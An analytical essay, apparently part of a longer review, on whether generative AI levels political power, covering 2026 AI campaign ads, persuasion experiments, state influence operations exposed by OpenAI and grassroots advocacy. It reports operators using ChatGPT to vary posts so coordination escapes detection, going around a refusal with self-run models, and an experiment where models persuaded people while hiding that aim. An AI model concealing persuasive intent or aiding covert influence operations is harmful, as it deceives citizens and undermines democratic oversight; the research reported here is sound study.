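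The study includes only the top two candidates in each general election, which is a more serious problem for the equalization thesis. In most partisan races, a "challenger" is therefore the nominee of a major party. The study leaves out candidates who lost a primary and third-party candidates who finished far behind, though a cheap tool should help them most.

Gueorguieva and colleagues also did not test whether AI content won votes. Simply comparing winners and losers would be misleading, because challengers use more AI and usually lose with or without it. A proper test would give AI tools to randomly chosen candidates, as the Kenyan trial did with shopkeepers.

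### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. These figures come from Poynter, a journalism institute, and are cited by Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, on the journalism site Nieman Lab.

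The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-made ads for the whole 2024 campaign. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports a rise from 33 ads and about $20 million in May to 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the group's count through October 11 at 220 ads and more than $137 million.

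These sums mostly measure reach. They estimate what sponsors paid to show the ads on television and online, and they include the full amount for an ad even if AI only replaced some stock footage. The $137 million spent on 220 ads averages about $620,000 per ad. A candidate at the 25th percentile of funding in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues had about a thirtieth of that for an entire campaign.

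A candidate's budget therefore has little to do with whether they publish AI content, but a great deal to do with whether they show it on television, as the third position predicts. However, the Wesleyan Media Project's method of finding AI ads exaggerates this contrast. The project relies on news reports, disclaimers, an advertising-data firm and its own staff's ability to spot AI visuals, so it is more likely to catch a notorious Senate ad than a council candidate's video on Facebook.

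AI ads were also still a small part of political advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) puts spending on US Senate ads alone at nearly $500 million between September 8 and 27. That is more than three times what all advertisers had spent on known AI ads since the campaign began.

Political actors can sometimes reach an audience without paying for it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes how the Californian candidate Spencer Pratt became prominent partly through widely shared AI videos. Fans made many of them, and Pratt shared them on his own accounts. AI lets some of a candidate's enthusiastic supporters make campaign videos for free. But Pratt was already famous from reality television, and an unknown candidate's fans would first have had to find each other.

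### Why Republicans used more AI

Pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the AI ads and 88% of the spending on them by October 11. Their larger overall ad spending explains little of this gap. Between September 28 and October 11, for example, the Wesleyan Media Project counted $267 million of Senate advertising for Republicans, or 58% of the two-party total, and $196 million for Democrats.

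Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Fortune that Republican voters react more favorably to AI because their leaders have championed it. Campaigns worry about how their supporters will see a new tactic, so Republican campaigns had less to fear from using AI. Habit may also explain some of the difference between the parties. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Republican consultants are more likely than Democratic ones to use AI every day.

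Democrats tried to campaign on their restraint in using AI. An ad by James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

Both national parties could afford to make AI ads and hire people who know how, so the split shows a difference in willingness. That difference could persist even if AI had closed every skill gap between them. It might in time create a skill gap, if Republican ad-makers gain experience that their rivals lack. But a party can hire ad-makers quickly, so that advantage may not last long.

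### Do AI-made ads persuade?

The most relevant experiments come from Higher Ground Labs, the progressive venture fund. For its *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024), agencies that work in Democratic politics made 15 short videos and images in August 2024. The ads used the issue of abortion to influence people's choice for president. Agencies followed one of four sets of instructions, each calling for more AI than the last. The research firm Grow Progress then helped test the ads and an unrelated placebo on 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states.

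AI-assisted ads sometimes did as well as ads by the industry's best human teams. Results improved as teams used more AI, and teams with more AI expertise matched the human-made ads with fewer resources. Higher Ground Labs found no backlash against AI.

The finding about expertise is consistent with the view that AI rewards judgment, and a new campaign may well lack that expertise. But the trials had only about four ads for each level of AI use, so one talented team could make a whole level look good. The trials also involved only professionals, so they can't show whether a volunteer with AI could match an agency.

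Here too, "as well as" is a loose claim. If the researchers divided the respondents evenly, about 2,370 people saw each ad. The formula used earlier for testing leaflets implies that a simple comparison of how many people in two such groups would vote for a candidate reliably detects only differences of about 4 percentage points or more. Comparing everyone who saw ads made with one level of AI use with everyone who saw ads made with another would lower that to about 2 points. Asking people about their preferences beforehand would make both comparisons more precise, but political ads usually have such small effects that the study could miss an AI ad being meaningfully worse than a human one.

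Higher Ground Labs also has a financial interest in campaigns adopting AI. Some later evidence is less favorable. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads. FiftyPlusOne sees growing evidence that AI campaign ads can backfire, and notes that Andrew Cuomo's AI ads about Zohran Mamdani were widely criticized in the 2025 race for mayor of New York.

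These findings may conflict less than they appear to. People can dislike an ad and still absorb its message, so an experiment on vote choice and a study of preferences can both be right. Viewers' reactions also depend on what an ad shows. A fabricated scene of an opponent is more likely to anger them than an AI-generated street in the background.

### How voters react to AI outreach

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied what people think of being contacted by AI. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The scenario randomly named a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and presented the purpose as informing or persuading.

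In both countries, people found outreach by AI less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also said they trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. People reacted similarly badly to attempts to persuade them, even by a human.

The researchers found a consistent penalty for AI on every outcome except willingness to take part in the conversation, so people who disapprove of a campaign's chatbot may talk to it anyway. In the same two researchers' separate chatbot experiment, a prominent AI label did not reduce the persuasive effect. The main harm may therefore be to the campaign's reputation. Still, imagining a conversation is easier than having one, and real voters can ignore a message.

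The penalty for using AI outreach probably differs between actors. An established party risks a valuable reputation, while an unknown candidate has less to lose but may get only one chance to make an impression. A group with many volunteers can avoid the penalty by sending them instead. If voters come to resent AI outreach, volunteers will become more valuable, and some poor but popular movements have more of them than their rich opponents do.

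Voters object more strongly to some other uses. In an AAPC Foundation poll that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice.

Such attitudes give campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI, and most do. Only 27% of the AI ads in Wesleyan's October count had a disclaimer. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, link the missing labels to the patchwork of state laws. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no labels on any of the 505 X posts whose images their detector had flagged. They also cite an experiment in which voters who saw an AI disclosure considered the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy. A candidate who labels AI content may thus lose support to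 one who does not, regardless of which is more skilled.

### Texting and technical help

Small campaigns are likely to find automated outreach appealing first for text messages. In the records that Gueorguieva and colleagues examined, the AI product that candidates most often reported buying was Prompt.io, a platform for texting voters, though only 18 candidates reported buying it. Calltime AI, which helps candidates raise money by phone, came next with 17.

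Suppose a campaign texts 20,000 voters and 3% of them reply. If each exchange takes five minutes, answering all 600 would take 50 hours. A party with a phone bank has enough people to do that, while a council candidate with four volunteers may leave most of the replies unanswered. An AI that answers them narrows a gap in staff, even if the four volunteers already write good texts. But the party can respond by texting 200,000 people, and it has someone to notice when the AI misstates the candidate's position.

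It is less clear whether small campaigns know how to use these tools well. A 2024 study that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite suggests that local consultants and candidates may be more likely than national campaigns to use generative AI. In their own data, candidates for the US Congress scored higher than candidates for state legislatures. Both findings could be true if local campaigns use AI mainly for work the public never sees, or if national campaigns have since caught up.

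Some candidates may not know that they are using AI. Many of the websites in the study came from companies that build sites for campaigns, and a company can use AI without telling its customers. Hiring one of these companies is an easy way for a candidate with no technical skill to get a decent website, but it leaves decisions about the content to a supplier who may know nothing about the district. A candidate who wants something better needs either AI expertise, which made a difference in the Higher Ground Labs trials, or enough money to hire it.

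### Team Mirai

Japan has the most impressive example of an outsider succeeding with AI. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and novelist, founded the party Team Mirai in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house of parliament that July. In February 2026, the party won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house.

Anno had tried the approach in 2024 as an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo. His AI avatar answered about 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. At five minutes per question, answering them by hand would have taken more than 700 hours, or about five people working eight hours a day for all 17 days. Few independents can afford that many staff, so the avatar made up for the shortage.

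A skill gap that AI closed is harder to find. Anno could build and adapt AI systems, which most politicians in established parties could not, and AI made that skill far more valuable in politics. AI thus complemented his existing skill, although he was an outsider. A new party of schoolteachers or farmers with the same chatbot subscription would not have had the same advantage.

Team Mirai has published much of its code, so other parties can copy its tools without having to invent them. They would still need someone to run and adapt the software, and they would get less attention for it, because an AI candidate who answers questions around the clock is less newsworthy after the first time. News coverage gave Anno an audience that a small party would otherwise have had to buy.

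It is also unclear from the party's seat count how many votes AI won. Japan fills 176 of its lower-house seats from party lists, in proportion to votes in large regions, so a new party can win seats with modest support spread across the country. The same support would probably have won no seats in the single-member districts of Britain or the United States. Team Mirai also differed from nearly all its rivals in declining to promise a cut in the consumption tax. And new parties can evidently rise fast in Japan by other means, since Sanseito, a right-wing populist party founded in 2020, won 14 upper-house seats in July 2025 without being known for AI.

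A better test would be a party that adopts Team Mirai's published tools but has no engineers among its leaders. If it grew nearly as fast, that would suggest Team Mirai's growth depended more on the tools and less on Anno's own skill.

### An attack ad in Shreveport

In Shreveport, Louisiana, AI worked against an incumbent who was short of money. When Mayor Adrian Perkins ran for reelection in 2022, a rival political action committee paid for a satirical television ad that used AI to put his face on an actor playing a schoolboy. In the ad, a principal scolds the boy for the city's crime and lack of jobs. Perkins later told the Associated Press that his campaign had too little money and staff to counter the ad, and that the ad was one of many reasons he lost.

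Losing candidates have a motive to blame an ad, and because Perkins did not reach the runoff, this one would have had to move a lot of votes to change the result. The ad also carried a label disclosing its use of AI. Its makers could have told the same joke with a lookalike, but AI let them use Perkins's actual face, and they paid to air it on television.

Today's AI would help a candidate in this position make a reply, but would do little to help them air it. Suppose an answering ad would cost $20,000 to produce and $80,000 to broadcast. If AI cuts the production cost to $1,000, the total falls from $100,000 to $81,000, which is still more than a campaign with $50,000 can afford. The saving matters much more online, where a candidate can post a video for free, but the people who saw the attack on television may never see the reply there.

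In the Texas Senate race, the target of an AI-generated attack had the money to respond. An ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico responded with an ad in which he walks through a warehouse of television sets playing the Republican attacks, rebuts them and accuses Paxton's side of lying. With national newspapers covering the race, he could also make the use of AI itself an issue.

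Advertisers spent more than $112 million on that race between September 8 and 27, and outside groups supplied 82.5% of it. Paxton himself spent almost nothing on ads in those weeks and didn't need to, because his allies were buying airtime. An AI attack that a Senate candidate can survive, or even exploit, may go unanswered when the target is a mayor with few wealthy allies and little local press coverage.

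## What covert influence operations show

In a covert influence operation, people try to sway the public while hiding who is behind the effort. Before generative AI, a large operation needed a large staff. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced the content for its operation around the 2016 American election, and the operation published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. One person with a chatbot could now write that many short posts in a day. But a chatbot wouldn't give that person an audience like that of the Russian content, which reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook.

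If writing was the main obstacle for amateurs, AI should let them run influence operations that only states could run before. If they mainly lacked an audience or a way into the news media, AI should mostly save money for states and their contractors.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Some of the best evidence comes from a website whose operators switched to AI while it was running. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly.org, which posed as an American news site with invented journalists. It belonged to a Russian-linked network that planted false stories about Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it.

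The researchers traced every article published before September 20, 2023 to another website, from which the operators had copied it almost word for word. Articles published from that day on had new wording, but many still used the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story published elsewhere the same day. One of the first reworded articles included a stray notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

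After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months. Wack and colleagues used those months for comparison because output had slumped just before the switch, which would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

With AI, the site also drew on more sources. Before that, it had copied mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT, whose articles already had the slant the operators wanted. With AI, they could take a story from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media and add the slant. Notes the AI left in some articles show that the operators had asked for a cynical tone toward NATO and the US government. They also had the AI score other outlets' stories for importance, presumably to help choose which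 to rewrite, so it did some of an editor's work as well as a writer's.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article, p, belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article spreads evenly over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site as a whole covered more. A site with one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would average zero. The longer list of sources is better evidence of a wider range.

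In a survey of 880 American adults, Wack and colleagues tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site began using AI and ten from after. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 1.2 points out of 100. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so a small loss of credibility is still possible.

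Before it used AI, DCWeekly published competent prose that it had stolen. AI gave the site more text, which nobody could trace with a simple search, but these articles mostly served to make the site look genuine. Its operators created the false stories about Ukraine separately, and the wider network spread them through social media and outlets in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt. An amateur could build a similar website with a template and a chatbot, but would not have the network to spread its stories.

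The state-backed operators also recovered quickly after the site was exposed in December 2023. Within months, several similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets in American cities.

### What a fluent speaker added

Foreign propagandists used to give themselves away with bad English. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested how much AI could help them in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. Then they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main claim of each original article.

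| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from prompts edited by a fluent speaker | 46.4% |
| The best article per topic from the edited prompts | 52.7% |

Propaganda written by GPT-3 raised agreement with its claims by 19.1 percentage points without help from a fluent English speaker. When a fluent speaker stated the claim clearly in the prompt and corrected the sample articles there, agreement rose another 2.9 points. Current models write fluent English even from a clumsily worded prompt, so a propagandist probably no longer needs that help.

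The 52.7% is likely too high because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the survey's own results, and some of those articles probably did well by luck. A propagandist would also have to test articles on readers to find the best ones, which is easier for a state than for an amateur.

### Operations that used ChatGPT

OpenAI regularly bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert operations and publishes what it finds. It often rates an operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation at level 1 stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts, while one at level 4 has reached mainstream media. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

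The table shows cases from three OpenAI reports published in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August).

| Operation | Likely operator | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Chinese law enforcement | Editing a status report | Almost no engagement |
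| Criticism of American data centers | A private contractor for Chinese provincial governments | Comments and images | Level 1 |
| Promotion of the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community | People in Russia | Social media posts | Bottom of level 3 |
| Posts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network | People in Russia | Posts and translations | Top of level 3 |
| Articles by an apparently nonexistent "Dr Manuel Godsin" | Someone in Russia | Articles for African news sites | Bottom of level 4 |
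| Defense of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Russian speakers and a for-hire actor in Pakistan | Comments and articles | Bottom of level 4 |

In nearly all of these cases, people added AI to older methods, such as fake accounts and invented experts. Most of the Burke Institute's content did not come from AI. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

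The Rybar case allows a rare comparison of similar AI content posted by different accounts. One ChatGPT user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six appeared on different X accounts. The most popular, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. The least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The tweets differed in wording, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, but wording is unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

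A large staff doesn't guarantee an audience either. The user associated with Chinese law enforcement described an operation with 300 people in one province and similar teams in others. Of the more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms counted in one of the user's reports, fewer than 150 (about 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

However, the state had other advantages that no chatbot gives an amateur. The user's reports described officers interrogating a woman over a tweet, putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives and making false accusations to employers. According to the reports, some dissidents posted less or gave up.

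ChatGPT also refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports mentioned Chinese models that the teams ran themselves, so ChatGPT's refusal did little to stop them.

### Who gets caught

These cases are not a random sample, because OpenAI can see only operations that use its own models, and careful operators may avoid those models or escape notice. Suppose 10 out of 100 operations reach a wide audience. If investigators catch 2 of those 10 and 60 of the other 90, only about 3% of the known cases will have reached a wide audience, compared with 10% of all operations.

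The bias could also run the other way, because successful operations attract more attention. If investigators caught 8 of the successes and 30 of the failures, successes would make up 21% of the known cases. Exposed operations therefore can't show how often covert influence works. This problem affects the comparison of Rybar's tweets less, because all six came from the same operation.

Operators also exaggerate to please their bosses, and OpenAI has its own interests. Its June report covered criticism of the data centers it depends on and false claims about its security. The company has a reason to portray such criticism as foreign, though it concluded that the posts drew on real public concerns and reached almost nobody.

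More recent cases spread further than the earliest ones. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above level 2. The two operations rated level 4 in February 2026 reached that level because news sites published their articles, while their social media pages attracted little interest.

None of this evidence measures persuasion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

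### What restrained people in Taiwan and India

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found obstacles to deceptive AI content other than cost and quality, so cheaper and better models would not necessarily produce a flood of it. The study is based on interviews with 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, officials and others who monitor propaganda, while those in India also included people who make political content.

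Indian creators worried about arrest, defamation charges and losing future clients, and many made their AI use obvious, for example with cartoonish images or watermarks. One consultant said this didn't weaken the message, because viewers who liked it didn't care whether the picture was real. Social context also limited deception. The head of a Taiwanese fact-checking organization could tell that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake, because a real endorsement would have made international news.

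Law and reputation restrain foreign states and anonymous troll groups that can discard their accounts much less than they restrain people who have an identity to protect and live within reach of the courts. A local amateur may therefore get less out of AI than a foreign professional, even if both could write equally well with the same model.

Daepp and colleagues found that AI mainly helped operators work across languages and formats, and vary the wording of posts so that coordination was harder to spot. Fact-checkers in Taiwan used to recognize Chinese operations by mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, but AI helps operators avoid such mistakes. One Taiwanese technologist grew suspicious of accounts that argued fluently both in Chinese on a local forum and in English about American politics.

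Technical safeguards mostly hindered people with few skills. Experts could run their own models, and well-funded campaigns could get around limits on distribution by paying influencers or buying access to the audiences of content farms, which attract followers to sell advertising or influence.

The creators who agreed to talk to researchers were probably more scrupulous than average, or wanted to seem so. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so the evidence about what deters creators comes mainly from India.

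### Contractors

Many political actors can hire someone to run an influence operation for them. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. OpenAI's cases also include contractors. Its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that resembled the work of a marketing company.

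GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, may be the most ambitious contractor. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained leaked documents that describe how it used AI to collect information from social media profiles and create personas that adapt their messages to an audience. The documents indicate that GoLaxy used such personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. The documents also mention a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released only after the election, so any personas used during the election must have relied on something else.

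Generative AI lowers a contractor's writing costs but not the cost of distribution. More clients could afford a campaign, but distribution would take up a larger share of what they paid. A proposal that a Rybar-linked user edited with ChatGPT fits this pattern. It offered election interference in Africa, including local agents and large events, and the user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that any of these plans went ahead.

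### Coordinated AI personas

Future operations may need far fewer people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behavior and work together to influence the public, though they describe the impact as "not predetermined."

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes AI swarms from coordinated personas that people still largely direct. In a swarm, the agents keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to how people respond and act with some independence. According to the paper, the components already exist, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. The known operations, including GoLaxy's as described in the leaked documents, look more like personas under human direction.

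Swarms of AI agents would do the most to close the gap in staff. If agents could maintain thousands of accounts, a small group could attempt what the Chinese police needed hundreds of people to do. The accounts would still start without followers, and platforms would try to remove them. The operation against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts within days, by the user's own count.

But a swarm might not need followers of its own if it replied to people in discussions that already had an audience. In the experiments with debaters, AI was persuasive in conversation, although the participants had agreed to talk. Many different voices can also create a false impression of consensus. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to believe a consensus was real when AI had varied the posts than when the posts were identical. Swarms are therefore the most plausible way for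 AI to let amateurs match states, but so far they are mostly a forecast.

### Language, volume and access

AI has largely closed the gap in language between skilled and unskilled actors, and anyone can now produce text in volume, but it has done little to close the gap in audience. It has partly closed the gap in access to the news media, because good writing can sometimes get an unknown author published.

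OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers an Iranian campaign. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), its operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, and placed almost 100 of them in small outlets. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years ago. At least one placement doesn't show that AI fooled an editor, because the article appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without staff review.

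A Russian operation in the same report had wider reach with less help from AI. Its operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's supporters in response. OpenAI called the operation the widest-reaching it had found, though AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the operators ran a fake research center, whose local staff apparently did genuine research without knowing who employed them.

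An amateur could copy the Iranian method more easily than the Russian one, but none of these operations is clearly the work of an amateur. The closest is the campaign for the alleged cult leader in Argentina, which concerned one man's legal case and had no obvious link to a state. It got articles into regional news outlets, but its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, and it too relied on a contractor. AI may have reduced a private group's need for its own skilled propagandists, but the group still needs money to hire people who can get its message published.

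## What grassroots movements and paid advocacy show

A tenants' group usually has no money to hire help. Its members write to officials, object to developments, speak at hearings and collect signatures in their spare time. AI can do much of the writing and research, so the equalization thesis should be strongest in grassroots politics. But officials took letters and petitions seriously partly because they required effort, and paid advocates can use the same tools.

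### Help for groups without staff

Hannah and Paul George, of Kent, England, estimated that they spent hundreds of hours on the planning process while opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. They then designed Objector, a service that scans a planning application for possible grounds for objection and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. It also writes the objection letter, a speech for the planning committee and videos to influence councillors, according to *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation.

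Objector gives residents knowledge of planning law that few of them have and that large developers pay for, so it should narrow the skill gap between the two groups. But it is as useful to wealthy homeowners as to anyone else, and it doesn't help people who want the new housing.

According to the committee's analysis, AI also helps people prepare testimony and request government records, and it may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. A volunteer can ask an ordinary chatbot to summarize a long environmental report or translate a leaflet for the neighbors. In the British opinion-writing experiment, AI made citizens' own writing seem clearer and more informative.

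It is hard to know how many small groups do any of this, because most surveys cover professionals. Only 13% of respondents to AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026) of political consultants do field or grassroots work, and they are paid consultants too. The closest figure for ordinary citizens is probably from early 2024, when detection software classified one in ten complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as AI-written. That figure is old, and it covers personal complaints about banks rather than political advocacy.

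AI may be more acceptable for recruiting supporters than earlier evidence suggests. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people judge campaign outreach more harshly when it comes from AI, but they asked all participants to imagine a campaign that opposed their own position. Movements mostly recruit people who already agree with them, and those people may mind AI outreach less.

### Getting supporters to act

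*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had told the model to persuade them to sign a real petition and not to reveal that aim. The petitions came from organizations such as the Woodland Trust, which wanted more protection for trees, and Refugee Action, which wanted to end a ban on work for asylum seekers. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization.

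The persuasive conversation, compared with a neutral chat, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised the average donation to the organization by 8 pence, about 5% of the bonus that participants could give away.

The researchers also compared versions of the AI with each other and found that those that changed attitudes more did not get more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but with only 15 versions, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.05 would run from about −0.48 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

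Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

A group that followed the best published advice on persuasion would therefore use the least effective strategy for mobilizing people, but it would lose little because even that strategy worked well. Skill in instructing the AI seems to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their minds, which should help inexperienced organizers.

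In an exploratory analysis, AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but produced signatures mainly among people who did. If the tenants want signatures by Friday, they would do better to contact their sympathizers than to argue with the undecided.

However, the researchers paid people to have these conversations. Suppose the tenants have 500 sympathizers on their email list. If all of them talked to the AI, the group might gain 64 to 99 signatures. If one in twenty did, it would gain three to five. An association with 50,000 names would gain a hundred times as many in either case. The small group does gain lasting reach from new signers who agree to receive updates. But signing a petition is easy, and the researchers did not test whether AI can get people to attend a meeting or withhold their rent.

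### What a letter is worth

A tenant who spends an evening writing to a committee about a rent bill shows that the bill matters to them, because someone who hardly cared wouldn't bother. Economists call this a costly signal, which officials can believe because it takes effort to fake. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner warn that language models weaken the signal by making credible letters trivial to produce.

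A hypothetical example shows how much information officials could lose. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that many constituents feel strongly about the bill. If they do, 500 letters will arrive half the time. If they don't, 500 letters will arrive only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the letters = odds before × (chance of 500 letters if many care ÷ chance if few care)

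The odds that many people care rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is a probability of 71%. If AI makes letters so easy to write that 500 arrive 80% of the time when many people care and 40% of the time when few do, the same 500 letters raise the probability only to 33%.

A group can't avoid the problem by refusing to use AI, because sending no letters also hurts it more. If the 500 letters don't arrive, the legislator's estimate falls to 12% in the first case and 8% in the second.

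Even before AI, officials discounted messages that were easy to send. Neblo (2025) told Congress that most people who contact it use low-cost digital channels, which can make their messages seem less authentic to staff. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to rely more on polls and town meetings as they lose trust in mail. Unlike the tenants, the landlords' association can afford to commission a poll, and it can also send a lobbyist.

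Filling a town meeting still takes effort, so it still works as a signal, but it favors people who are free that evening. Kelly Hickler, a planner, explains in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that online comments opened the process to people with caregiving responsibilities, shift work or disabilities. These groups will lose the most if officials go back to counting the people in the room.

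### Do legislators notice?

This would matter little if officials could recognize AI-written letters and ignore them. Kreps and Kriner tested whether they could in 2020, using GPT-3. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and the researchers trained the model on these to write its own. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

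Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to human-written ones. On gun control and health policy, the reply rates were almost identical. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for AI-written emails was about 4 points lower.

A reply does not prove that anybody believed the letter, since some offices answer nearly everything. GPT-3 also made mistakes that a careful reader could catch. In one letter, for example, "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Current models seldom make such mistakes, so the gap has probably shrunk since 2020, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them. The Social Science Research Council describes a planned experiment on whether people become less willing to write to politicians once they know that AI may be writing many of the letters.

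Legislators who take letters seriously may have the most to lose. Writing as an elected representative in *Arguing with the Machine*, McCabe says that anyone who tries to answer every AI-generated argument point by point will have little time left for constituents.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that congressional staff use AI to sort constituent mail. If an office sees only a count of letters for and against a bill, a clear letter counts no more than a clumsy one. AI would then give little advantage to weak writers and a large one to whoever could generate the most letters.

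### The Southern California air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7 to 5 against new rules that would have charged fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

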